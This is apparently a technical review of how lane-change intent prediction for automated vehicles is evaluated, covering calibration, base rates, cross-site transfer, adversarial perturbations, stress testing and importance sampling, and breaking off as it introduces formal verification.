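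Drone recordings also lack the gaps that a car's own sensors produce, so Kılınç and colleagues added some. They hid each neighbouring vehicle 80% of the time and measured balanced accuracy, the average recall over the three manoeuvres. When the program filled each gap with the vehicle's last known position and speed, the accuracy of the filter with boosted trees fell only from 94.5% to 94.1%. When it treated hidden vehicles as absent, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.0%. Accuracy fell much further when the target vehicle's own movement was hidden as well. The version with Gaussian mixtures fell to about 65% when it used one frame at a time, but reached about 85% with a memory of 3.2 seconds.

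Scoring each frame separately also misses unstable predictions. Suppose a model's prediction for a lorry alternates between "keep" and "left" several times a second. Its accuracy might be acceptable, but a car acting on those predictions would repeatedly brake and release. Kılınç and colleagues therefore count how often the prediction changes from frame to frame. Their filter with boosted trees changed its prediction about a third less often than similar trees that received ten frames at once, with comparable accuracy. They also measure how many lane changes a model predicts continuously from a given time until the vehicle crosses the line, which is closer to what a planner needs than a single correct frame.

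### How many alarms are right?

How useful an alarm is depends on the base rate, which here is the share of driving time that falls just before a lane change. highD contains about 5,600 lane changes in 45,000 km of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that distance takes 450 hours to drive. The last three seconds before every lane change add up to 4.7 hours, so the base rate is about 1%.

Suppose a model has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning that it raises an alarm in 2% of the moments when no lane change follows. In 10,000 moments, it would produce these results:

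| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change follows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No lane change follows | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are right, or 32%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the base rate:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

When p is small, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. Perfect recall would raise the precision in this example only from 32% to 34%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half the alarms to be right, and to about 0.11% for 90% to be right.

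On a test set where half the samples precede a lane change, the same model would have a precision of 98%. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) describes resampling as a direct and effective remedy for the shortage of lane changes, and cites a study in which equal numbers of samples from each class worked best for detecting them. This supports balancing the training set, but the test set should have the same mix as real traffic. Alternatively, a developer can measure recall and the false-positive rate on balanced data, then calculate precision using a realistic base rate. This works only if the lane-keeping samples are typical of real driving, including its awkward moments.

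Kılınç and colleagues used a test set with equal numbers of the three manoeuvres, and their most accurate filter had a precision of almost 99% for both left and right changes. It wrongly predicted a change in 1.7% of lane-keeping samples and caught about 93% of lane changes. Their four-second horizon raises the base rate to about 1.4%, but even at that rate only about 43% of the filter's alarms would be right.

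Even that estimate is rough, because each evaluation sample contains only about 160 lane-keeping cases, and 1.7% of 160 is about three. If a model raised no false alarms in 160 independent cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.9% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.11% would take about 2,800 cases with no false alarms.

Developers can also count alarms per vehicle instead of per moment. For their tests of early warning, Kılınç and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of lane-keeping vehicles trigger an alarm at any point while they are in view. Even at that rate, a car that always has six neighbours would get about 77 false alarms an hour if each neighbour had a 5% chance of triggering one every 14 seconds, which is roughly how long a typical vehicle in highD stays in view.

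### Checking the probabilities

False alarms do less harm if the car responds in proportion to the probability, for example by easing off at 30% and braking at 90%. For this to work, the probabilities have to be calibrated. The usual test sorts predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often a lane change followed. The expected calibration error combines the bins:

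calibration error = Σ (share of samples in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

Kılınç and colleagues measured errors of 0.093 for the filter with Gaussian mixtures and 0.056 for the one with boosted trees. They then fitted a correction called isotonic regression on a separate set of vehicles. It replaces each probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions, and never reverses the order of two predictions. The correction reduced the errors to 0.036 and 0.022 and changed balanced accuracy by less than a point. Before the correction, when the version with boosted trees gave a lane change a probability of 20% to 40%, drivers changed lanes considerably more often than that, which the average error of 0.056 did not show.

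These probabilities apply only to the balanced test set, where two-thirds of the samples precede a lane change. If the model gives a lane change a calibrated probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, only twice the 2 to 1 odds for a random sample from that set. On the road, where the odds start at 1 to 99, doubling them gives a probability of about 2%. A prediction of 99% on the balanced set would correspond to 33% on the road. An engineer can apply this correction to every prediction, but needs the right base rate, which is higher near a motorway exit than on a straight stretch.

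On realistic data, a low calibration error can be misleading for the opposite reason. Suppose that in 9,900 of 10,000 moments a model gives a lane change a probability of 0.5%, which is exactly right. In the other 100 it predicts 80%, but a lane change follows in only 40. The calibration error is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, which looks excellent even though the model's probability is twice as high as it should be whenever it predicts a lane change. Developers should therefore report each bin separately, especially the bins with probabilities high enough to make the car brake.

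Calibration at the lowest predicted risks matters just as much. *CoSel* (2026) tests the motion predictor of a driving system that can combine its own sensors with roadside sensors and information from other vehicles, using 5,962 frames from two simulated towns. For each frame, the researchers drew 15 possible paths for the car at constant speed, then compared the predicted risks with how often the paths hit another road user in the log. With the car's own detections alone, the average calibration error was 0.074, but 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit something. Adding roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, which suggests that the car hadn't detected many of the missed road users. Recalibration can't fix this, because it would have to raise the risk of every apparently clear path by the same amount.

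In the middle of the range, the predicted risk was too high rather than too low. With roadside sensors, paths with a predicted risk of 65% hit something only 46% of the time. The average error counts these overestimates, which make a car too cautious, the same as errors at zero predicted risk, which can make it drive into someone.

### Testing in another place

In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained in one country works in another. They used two drone datasets, exiD from Germany and a similar one from Hong Kong that covers 99,842 vehicles at five sites over 13.8 hours. Their transformer uses one second of positions and distances to predict whether a vehicle will change lane within four seconds. Because Hong Kong drives on the left, they mirrored its traffic. They also matched the frame rates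 and took the same number of samples from each dataset, half of them lane keeping. The table gives the accuracy for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on Germany | Tested on Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.44% | 71.94% |
| Hong Kong | 81.96% | 75.63% |
| Both | 86.29% | 75.95% |

The abstract contrasts 85.44% with 71.94%, a drop of 13.5 points. Most of that drop is not due to where the model was trained, because the transformer trained in Hong Kong scored only 75.63% there. Hong Kong's lane changes seem harder to predict, or less suited to a network whose design the team had tuned on German data. Training on data from the other place lowered the score by 3.7 points in Hong Kong and 3.5 points in Germany.

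The abstract also gives an accuracy of 86.84% for training on both datasets, but in the results that figure is for a transformer trained and tested only on German vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 m/s. The transformer trained on both countries did slightly better in each country than the one trained on that country alone, so a manufacturer may not need a separate model for every market. It would still need to test the model in each market, because a single score for both countries would not show the ten-point gap between them.

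German traffic was faster, so De Cristofaro and colleagues restricted the speeds to test whether the difference explained the losses. They concluded that it didn't, but the results are mixed. With similar speeds, the loss from training in the wrong country was 7.4 points in Germany and only 0.8 in Hong Kong.

The roads are another possible explanation. The team describes splitting each dataset 80/20 without holding out whole sites, so a model tested in its own country may have trained on the same stretches of road. Part of its advantage could then come from learning features of the roads rather than how people drive. Testing the German model at a German site not in its training data would help separate the two, and De Cristofaro and colleagues say that further work should distinguish driving style from differences in the scenarios.

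The cooperation-aware study also tested seven of its models on highD's recordings from Germany, after training them only on NGSIM's recordings from California. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation-aware model | 97.0% | 82.3% |
| Transformer | 96.5% | 78.3% |
| Graph network | 95.9% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| VWC | 92.1% | 82.9% |
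| Hierarchical LSTM | 91.1% | 80.4% |
| Behaviour cloning | 84.6% | 78.2% |

Every model did worse on highD than on NGSIM, and the F1 score of the cooperation-aware model fell from 0.970 to 0.773. The transformer dropped from second place to sixth, while VWC, which was fifth on NGSIM, had the highest accuracy on highD. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 12 points to less than five.

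The researchers attribute the losses to differences in traffic density, road geometry and camera position. If leakage raised their NGSIM scores, some of the drop would have appeared even with new vehicles on the same Californian road. The 82% is also hard to judge without knowing the mix of manoeuvres in the highD samples. Always predicting lane keeping would have scored 69% on the NGSIM windows, and would score higher on a test set with fewer lane changes.

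### When displacement error misleads

Because average and final displacement error (ADE and FDE) ignore direction, the motion predictor with the larger error can be the safer one. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is passing a lorry 2.5 metres wide, each in the middle of a lane 3.75 metres wide, which leaves 1.55 metres between them. One predictor predicts that the lorry will stay in the middle of its lane, but the lorry moves 1.6 metres to the left and hits the car. The FDE is 1.6 metres. Another predictor places the lorry in the correct lane but eight metres too far forward. Its FDE is five times as large, but the car can pass safely.

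Many predictors output several possible paths, and developers often score only the one closest to what happened. A predictor can therefore score well as long as one of its paths is right. But the car has to act before the right path is known. If one of six paths is correct and the other five cross into the car's lane, the predictor gets a perfect score, but the car may brake unnecessarily.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) examined how displacement error relates to driving performance. They paired one planner with each of three neural predictors (MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer) and ran the pairs through 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. The planner received six possible paths for each road user. Da and colleagues scored the drives on collisions, comfort and travel time, and correlated several measures of the predictions with the overall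 driving score. They reversed the sign of the errors, so a useful measure should have a positive correlation.

| Measure | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| FDE, sign reversed | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Spread of the predicted paths | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Proposed combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Driving was somewhat worse in scenarios with smaller prediction errors. Average displacement error (ADE) was almost unrelated to collisions, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.12, and smaller errors went with slightly more collisions.

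The study shows that a low ADE in a scenario doesn't mean the car drove well there, but it doesn't show that a more accurate predictor makes a car drive worse. Each correlation was calculated across different scenarios with the same predictor, so differences between the scenarios could explain it. In slow, dense traffic, for example, vehicles cover little distance and errors are small, but the car also makes slow progress and may have to brake often. To choose between predictors, a developer would need to run them through the same scenarios with the same planner and compare the collisions and hard braking.

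The proposed alternative, ED-Eva, rewards accuracy in simple scenes and variety in critical ones:

score = P × spread + (1 − P) × (−ADE)

A separate neural network estimates P, the probability that the scene is critical, with a precision of 89%. The spread is proportional to the area the predicted positions cover. At a junction, a planner should receive predictions for an oncoming car both turning and going straight on, while on a quiet motorway one accurate path may be enough.

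Da and colleagues found that this score was the only one with a positive correlation for all three predictors. But correlations of 0.18 to 0.27 account for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving performance. When P is close to 1, accuracy hardly counts in the formula, so a predictor could raise its score by scattering paths at random. The formula also adds an area to a distance, so measuring in feet instead of metres could change the ranking. The score is better suited to flagging scenes for closer study than to deciding which predictor to put in a car.

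### Breaking errors down by situation

A simpler approach is to keep displacement error but report it separately for different kinds of scene. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) for AgentFormer, a transformer that forecasts three seconds of movement from two seconds of history. They ran it with and without a map on 9,041 samples from nuScenes, and grouped the scenes by number of road users and road shape.

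| Scenes | ADE with map | ADE without map | FDE with map | FDE without map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.86 m | 1.98 m | 3.89 m | 4.21 m |
| Straight road | 1.82 m | 1.95 m | 3.81 m | 4.15 m |
| Curved road | 2.26 m | 2.43 m | 4.97 m | 5.41 m |
| One road user | 2.07 m | 2.24 m | 4.67 m | 5.16 m |
| Nine or more road users | 1.82 m | 1.98 m | 3.71 m | 4.17 m |

With a map, the average error is 24% higher on curved roads than on straight ones. This barely affects the overall average, because curved roads account for only about 7% of the samples, a share inferred from the averages. If the error on curved roads doubled, the overall average error would rise by only about 0.16 metres. A developer who compared two predictors by their overall error could easily choose the one that is worse on curved roads.

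Removing the map increased the overall ADE by only 6%, although Liu and colleagues describe the model as heavily dependent on it. More surprisingly, errors were smaller in crowded scenes than in scenes with a single road user. Liu and colleagues suggest that other road users provide helpful context. Another possibility is that crowded traffic moves more slowly, so road users travel less far and errors in metres tend to be smaller. Dividing each error by the distance travelled, or comparing scenes with similar speeds, would help distinguish these explanations.

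Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that they will measure how the distance to other road users affects predictions, but their experiments group scenes by the number of road users, not by how close they are. The experiments therefore don't compare errors for a vehicle beside the car with errors for one 80 metres away, which is the comparison most relevant to safety. The paper does show two junction scenes in which the predicted paths lead to collisions even with a map. Liu and colleagues propose that a model should count as safe only if it does well in every category, but they set no threshold for doing well.

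For a lane-change model, useful categories would include vehicle type (lorry or car), traffic density, and whether the vehicle is moving towards the car's lane or away from it. But combining categories quickly leaves few samples in each. About 650 of the 9,041 samples are on curved roads, and if one in ten of those involved a vehicle moving towards the car's lane, only 65 would remain.

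## How are errors in dangerous situations searched for before release?

A model's most dangerous errors may be too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. If a model fails in a fraction p of cut-ins, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cut-ins is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cut-ins without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cut-ins without a failure. At the rate in the highD recordings, about one cut-in every 53 km, a car would have to drive about 16 million kilometres to encounter them. If the model failed once along the way, the developer would need about 474,000 cut-ins instead. The developer would also have to start the count again after any change to the model.

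Simulation is faster, but it also takes many runs to find rare failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) put a commercial truck's planning software through 2,000 simulated cut-ins with random sensor errors. This took 26 hours and produced no collisions, which shows only that the collision rate in that simulation is probably below 0.15%. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash in any one time step at between one in a billion and one in a million, so even huge datasets give noisy estimates.

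Scores on held-out recordings don't show which models are fragile. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), several models had similarly low errors on unaltered recordings but differed in how much small changes to the input affected them. Developers therefore look for failures by editing recorded scenes, optimising small changes to a vehicle's movements, generating new roads and traffic, or searching a simulator for likely paths to a collision.

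### Controlled edits

In a controlled edit, testers change something that shouldn't matter and measure how much the prediction shifts. For example, moving a parked car by five metres shouldn't alter the estimated chance that a lorry will pull out.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, built an early benchmark of this kind from Waymo's motion dataset:

1. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might influence the automated car.
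2. The team counted a road user as relevant if even one of the five had marked it.
3. They deleted all the others, about 87% of road users on average.
4. They ran each prediction model on both versions of the scene and compared its errors.

The second step keeps the test fair, because if the deleted road users had no influence on the car, the path it took in the recording is still the right answer.

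For one model, MultiPath++, the average error of the closest of six forecasts rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But in individual scenes the error changed by 0.141 metres on average, or 37.5% of the original error. The overall average changed less because the error fell in 43% of scenes and rose in most of the others. Across six versions of the models, the average change per scene was 25% to 38%. The error changed very little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as eight.

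Roelofs and colleagues found that the predicted path sometimes did not follow the road layout after the deletions. They suspect that the models had partly inferred where the road was from other vehicles, although the input included a map. Scenes with few road users may also be rare in the training data. When the team deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres.

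Some of the changes in prediction may be legitimate. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that people labelled the road users one at a time, but the test removes them in groups. In a queue of five cars, for instance, labellers were instructed to mark only the car directly ahead. Deleting the other four removes a good reason to expect the remaining car to brake.

Newer models still react to these deletions. *Super Agents and Confounders* measured average changes of 12.7% and 17.0% for two of them. In the same study, five copies of another model, trained from different random starting weights, agreed on which road users improved the prediction only slightly more than if each had picked them at random. A good result for one training run may therefore not hold for the next, so a developer has to test the exact copy that will go into the car.

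Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, made the test harder by keeping the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users out of training, then deleting those road users at test time. Average displacement error was about 24% higher than on scenes like those in training, whereas with an ordinary random split it differed by less than 1%. The deletions don't explain the whole increase. One of the five models receives only the car's own past movement, so deleting other road users can't affect it, yet its error was also 6% higher. These scenes must be somewhat harder in themselves.

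### Optimised perturbations

Editing a model's input tests whether its predictions depend on something that someone already suspects. A program can also search for the small change to a vehicle's recent movements that causes the largest prediction error. This change is called an optimised perturbation. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the first study of this kind, found that such changes could make an automated car brake hard for no reason.

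The method resembles training in reverse, because it keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the error. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, did it as follows:

1. They worked out the acceleration and the curvature of the path at each moment of a recorded drive.
2. They calculated how the prediction error would change if each of these values rose slightly.
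3. They moved every value a little in the direction that increased the error, by no more than 2 m/s² or 0.05 per metre in total.
4. They recalculated the vehicle's path, kept it within 0.9 metres of the original, and repeated the process 100 times.

The 0.9-metre limit keeps a car 1.7 metres wide inside a 3.5-metre lane. Following *AdvDO* (2022), Schumann and colleagues change acceleration and curvature instead of positions, which produces paths that a real vehicle could drive.

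They also limited changes to the vehicle's future path. Otherwise, the search could alter the approach so much that a left turn in the recording is no longer possible. A model that then predicts "straight on" would be right, but a comparison with the recording would count it as wrong. The table shows the results for 1,024 left turns in a driving simulator, with predictions 1.2 seconds ahead.

| What the search could change | Average error | Average acceleration |
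|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Past acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future, keeping the same manoeuvre | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity. Imposing the physical limits and preserving the manoeuvre removed about 97% of the apparent increase in error, but the remaining error is still more than twice the original.

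A second search, for hidden collisions, altered the vehicle's future path so that it hit the automated car, while keeping the model's prediction close to its original one. This worked in at least 70% of cases, with the model still predicting a safe turn 1.2 seconds before impact. A better model may not have done much better, because the largest change to the past path averaged only about seven centimetres. If nearly identical pasts can lead to either a safe turn or a collision, no model can reliably predict which will follow. It might be safer for the car to keep more distance.

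*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea more directly to intent. It searched for changes to a vehicle's recorded path that shifted the predicted path by an average of two metres sideways, enough to suggest a false turn or lane change, or three metres forwards or backwards. The search needs no access to the model's weights. It starts with a large random change that succeeds, then repeatedly shrinks it, keeping each step only if the prediction still shifts far enough. Changes of less than 0.45 metres succeeded in 41% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On nuScenes, giving the Trajectron++ model a map reduced the success rate from 78% to 41%.

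Li and colleagues counted a case as a success only if a vehicle could physically drive the altered path. But they compared the new prediction with the original future, so some of the altered histories may really point towards a different manoeuvre. The success rates also don't measure how often predictions would fail on the road. A sensor could easily misplace a vehicle by 0.45 metres, but its errors would rarely follow the pattern the search found.

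### Scenario generation

Perturbations stay close to a recorded scene, whereas scenario generation creates roads or traffic that nobody has recorded. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took recorded roads and bent them:

new sideways position = old sideways position + f(distance ahead − 5 m)

Here f is zero up to five metres ahead and then describes a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples. The program tried different bends for each scene and kept the one that put most of the predicted path off the road. To keep the scene drivable, it slowed the vehicle whenever its speed exceeded:

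maximum speed = √(friction × gravity × radius of the bend)

With their friction value of 0.7, a bend with a 50-metre radius allows about 67 km/h.

One neural network, LaneGCN, predicted an off-road path in 1% of the original scenes and 66% of the altered ones. The 66% is based on the worst bend the program found for each scene, so the rate for random bends would be lower. A simple rule-based model that follows the lane stayed on the road throughout, which confirms that the bends were drivable. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads and found real places where the network failed.

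A generator that tests intent prediction has to change what other drivers do. *RiskFlow* (2026) generates events such as forced cut-ins and emergency braking. *CounterScene* (2026) shows that it matters which vehicle the generator alters. When the generator chose the vehicle by its causal role in the scene, the generated traffic differed from the recorded traffic by an average of 0.72 metres. Choosing at random, by distance or by time to collision gave differences of 1.00 to 1.04 metres and fewer collisions. If the chosen vehicle has no natural reason to come near the car being tested, the generator has to make that vehicle drive very oddly to cause a crash.

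Most of this work uses closed-loop simulation, in which the car acts on its predictions and other road users react. Replaying a recording instead can produce false failures. If the automated car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed vehicle behind it may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. A simulation can also control different road users in different ways. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a neural network generates the dangerous vehicle's movements, the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.

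### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a collision. Warner and colleagues used it on the truck planner that had survived 2,000 random cut-ins. At every time step, their program adds an error to the truck's measurement of where the other vehicle is. It then scores the run:

- each error earns the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely errors cost more;
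- a collision adds no further penalty;
- a run without a collision loses 5,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre of the smallest distance between the vehicles.

Other things being equal, a near miss at one metre scores 1,000 points more than one at two metres, so the program gets useful feedback before it finds a collision. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to choose higher-scoring errors in later runs.

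The probability model keeps the errors plausible. The standard deviation of the error along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, so it is 1.8 metres at 40 metres. Sideways errors are smaller, at a little over 0.2 metres. Warner and colleagues did not measure a particular sensor, but chose these values as the most error that a sensor specification would allow.

A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, generates many error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those, and repeats.

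| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

After the program had learned how to cause collisions, 94.6% of runs ended in one, so this figure doesn't directly measure how often the truck would crash. Stress testing found failures efficiently, but most followed the same pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. The diffusion method found fewer failures, but they were more varied and much more likely to occur under the assumed sensor errors.

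Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each of the diffusion method's nine collisions. Four would have required braking at more than 7 m/s², which was beyond what the truck could do, so they attributed only the other five to the planner.

### From failures found to a failure rate

Importance sampling can turn the results of a biased search into an estimate of the real failure rate. A developer makes dangerous events more common in the test, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

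estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the runs that failed

Here n is the total number of runs, p(x) is the probability of run x in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 on the road involves an abrupt cut-in, but the developer includes one in half of all test runs. Each run with an abrupt cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, all of them with abrupt cut-ins, the estimated collision rate on the road is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 encounters. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about 100,000 runs to see one collision.

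The estimate is weak for ordinary encounters. The other 500 runs were ordinary encounters, and none ended in a collision. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the collision rate in such encounters is below 0.6%, a limit 600 times the estimated total. The developer still needs separate evidence that the model is safe in the situations the test made less common.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses importance sampling to decide how the most critical nearby vehicle should behave. It scores each possible manoeuvre by multiplying the probability that a driver makes it by the probability that it causes a crash. A cut-in with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a 20% chance of a crash would score 0.0002. The crash probability comes from a model of a human driver, used in place of the automated car, so the test may rarely include situations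 that people handle easily but the car does not.

The result also depends on p(x), the assumed mix of real traffic. If abrupt cut-ins happen once in 2,000 encounters, the true rate in the example is five times the estimate. *TeraSim* (2025) notes that a fixed list of test scenarios can't give a crash rate because it doesn't match how often each situation occurs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives simulated drivers a small chance of making each of several human errors, then adjusts those chances until the mix of simulated crash types is as close as possible to real crash statistics. The adjustment assumes that doubling the chance of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so the program repeats the calculation several times.

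### One cut-in from search to retest

In an invented example that combines these methods, an automated car travelling at 120 km/h is again about to pass a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. The developer has the search vary the gap between them when the lorry starts to move over, the lorry's speed, how long the lane change takes, and whether a slower vehicle is ahead of the lorry. The probability of each combination comes from recordings. The car starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second after the model's estimated probability of a left lane change passes 50%.

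Stress testing finds a collision when the lorry starts from 36 metres ahead, takes seven seconds to change lane, and has an empty road in front of it. The model's estimated probability of a lane change passes 50% only as the lorry crosses the line, 2.2 seconds after it began to move across. The gap is then 11.6 metres, and the car hits the lorry at a relative speed of 26 km/h. The car needed a gap of about 16 metres to avoid the collision, so a prediction 0.4 seconds earlier would have been enough. The developer lists this collision as avoidable, separately from cases such as a lorry swerving across from ten metres ahead.

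To find the cause, the developer adds only a slower vehicle in front of the lorry. The estimate now passes 50% after 1.2 seconds, and the car brakes in time. Deleting the slower vehicle from several other runs turns successes into collisions. The developer then checks the training data and finds that nearly every lorry that moved left was catching up with something, so the model could achieve a low loss by relying on that clue. But lorry drivers also move left to let traffic join from a slip road.

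To retrain the model, the developer adds examples of lorries changing lanes to the left with an empty road ahead. The new data also need to include lorries that drift within their lane on an empty road, or the model may start to predict a lane change whenever the road ahead of a lorry is clear.

The developer then tests the retrained model on variants set aside before retraining, with other gaps and speeds, a curved road, or a coach in place of the lorry. If the model avoids 98% of the collisions it was retrained on but only 70% of those on curved roads, the repair is too narrow, and the developer has to find out what is different about curves. Once the model passes, 3,000 runs without a failure on fresh random variants would put the failure rate for this kind of cut-in below 0.1%. The developer also has to count false alarms in ordinary traffic and run the whole search again, because retraining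 can introduce new failures.

Warner and colleagues tested whether a failure extends beyond the scene where the search found it. They moved the cut-in five metres closer and five metres further away, and used the error-making program without training it further. All 100 runs at each distance ended in a collision. They did not retrain their planner, but developers can use the same check after a repair to see whether the failure is gone or now occurs when the cut-in is a few metres closer or further away.

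### Could the failures happen on a real road?

Navarro and colleagues warn that a simulated vehicle may cause a failure because it moves implausibly, not because the model is weak. Results from Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Physical limits remove only some of the implausible cases, since a lorry can change lane three times in ten seconds but hardly any driver would do it. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that optimising only for danger can produce unrealistic behaviour, while tight realism constraints can make the search less effective.

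One response is to start from real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves crash records that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. Another is to repeat the test in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. This removes failures caused by a defect in one simulator, but it could also discard a real failure that only one of them models well, such as a skid on a wet road.

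An unrealistic scene can still expose a real fault. In the example above, the controlled edit showed that the model relied on one clue, so it wouldn't matter much if the exact cut-in never happened. A developer can look for the same dependence in ordinary recordings, where realism isn't in doubt.

### Simulated drivers that are learned models

Many simulators now use neural networks for the other drivers, often trained on the same kinds of recordings as the model under test, so both can have the same gaps. If the recordings contain no lorries that pull out with an empty road ahead, the simulated lorries may never do it and the intent model may never learn to predict it. The model would then pass its tests and first encounter such a lorry on a public road.

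Hand-written driver models avoid this problem but have others. The Intelligent Driver Model never changes lanes, and it brakes for the vehicle ahead more consistently than most people do. Warner and colleagues found that a planner based on it collided in 40.1% of their random cut-ins, while the commercial planner never did. Earlier studies had mostly shown that stress testing works on simple planners like this one, whose failures are much easier to find.

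Developers can reduce the risk by training the simulated drivers on recordings from different places, and by comparing the simulated drivers' gaps, reaction times and lane changes with those in recordings held back from training. They can also rerun each important failure with several kinds of simulated driver. If the car collides only when one network controls the lorry, developers need to check that network's driving first.

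### Repairs that fit only the failures found

Retraining on generated failures helps, but the published results are modest. When Bahari and colleagues retrained LaneGCN on their altered roads, the share of scenes with an off-road prediction fell from 66% to 46%, and the model's error on ordinary roads did not change. The test used the same three types of bend as the retraining, so the improvement might well be smaller on kinds of road the program can't generate.

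Broader changes to training can help more generally. Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users during training, without using the human labels. For one version of MultiPath++, this reduced the average change when irrelevant road users were deleted from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the error on unedited scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. The repair in *Super Agents and Confounders* limits how much information about other road users reaches the prediction. It reduced the change only from 17.0% to 14.8% for one model and from 12.7% to 11.6% for the other, and retrained copies still disagreed about which road users were helpful.

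Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested a defense that doesn't target particular failures. The method makes 20 copies of a vehicle's recorded movements, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting predictions. This reduces the effect of input changes that cause errors only in a very specific form.

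On recordings from German roundabouts, perturbations of up to 0.25 metres raised the error of Trajectron++ from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. Adding noise in both training and use reduced the error under perturbation to 0.487 metres but tripled the error on unaltered recordings to 0.376 metres. For a second model, ADAPT, adding noise only in use lowered both errors slightly. Too much noise with the same method raised the error of Trajectron++ under perturbation to 10.6 metres. A developer therefore has to tune the method for each model and measure its effect on accuracy in ordinary traffic, where the car will spend nearly all its time.

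After any of these repairs, a new search should use a different method or different starting points, since repeating the old search mostly tests whether the model has learned the cases it failed before. Even if the new search finds nothing, it may have missed some failures. Only a proof covering every input in a range could rule out failures within that range.

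## What can be proved about an intent model, and what guards against its remaining errors?

Formal verification can supply a proof of this kind. A verifier takes a whole region of inputs and a condition on the model's output. It then either proves that the condition holds everywhere in the region, returns an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write the general form as:

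for every input x: if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true

Here f is the model, P describes the region and Q describes the acceptable outputs. For an intent model, P could be "the lorry is already over the line and moving left", and Q could be "the probability of a left lane change is at least 50%".

### Checking a decision tree

Suppose an invented decision tree has four paths:

| Path | Probability of a left change |
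|---|---|
| Sideways speed above 0.3 m/s, gap in the left lane above 20 m | 90% |
| Sideways speed above 0.3 m/s, gap of 20 m or less | 40% |
| Sideways speed of 0.3 m/s or less, under 0.2 m from the line | 60% |
| Sideways speed of 0.3 m/s or less, 0.2 m or more from the line | 5% |

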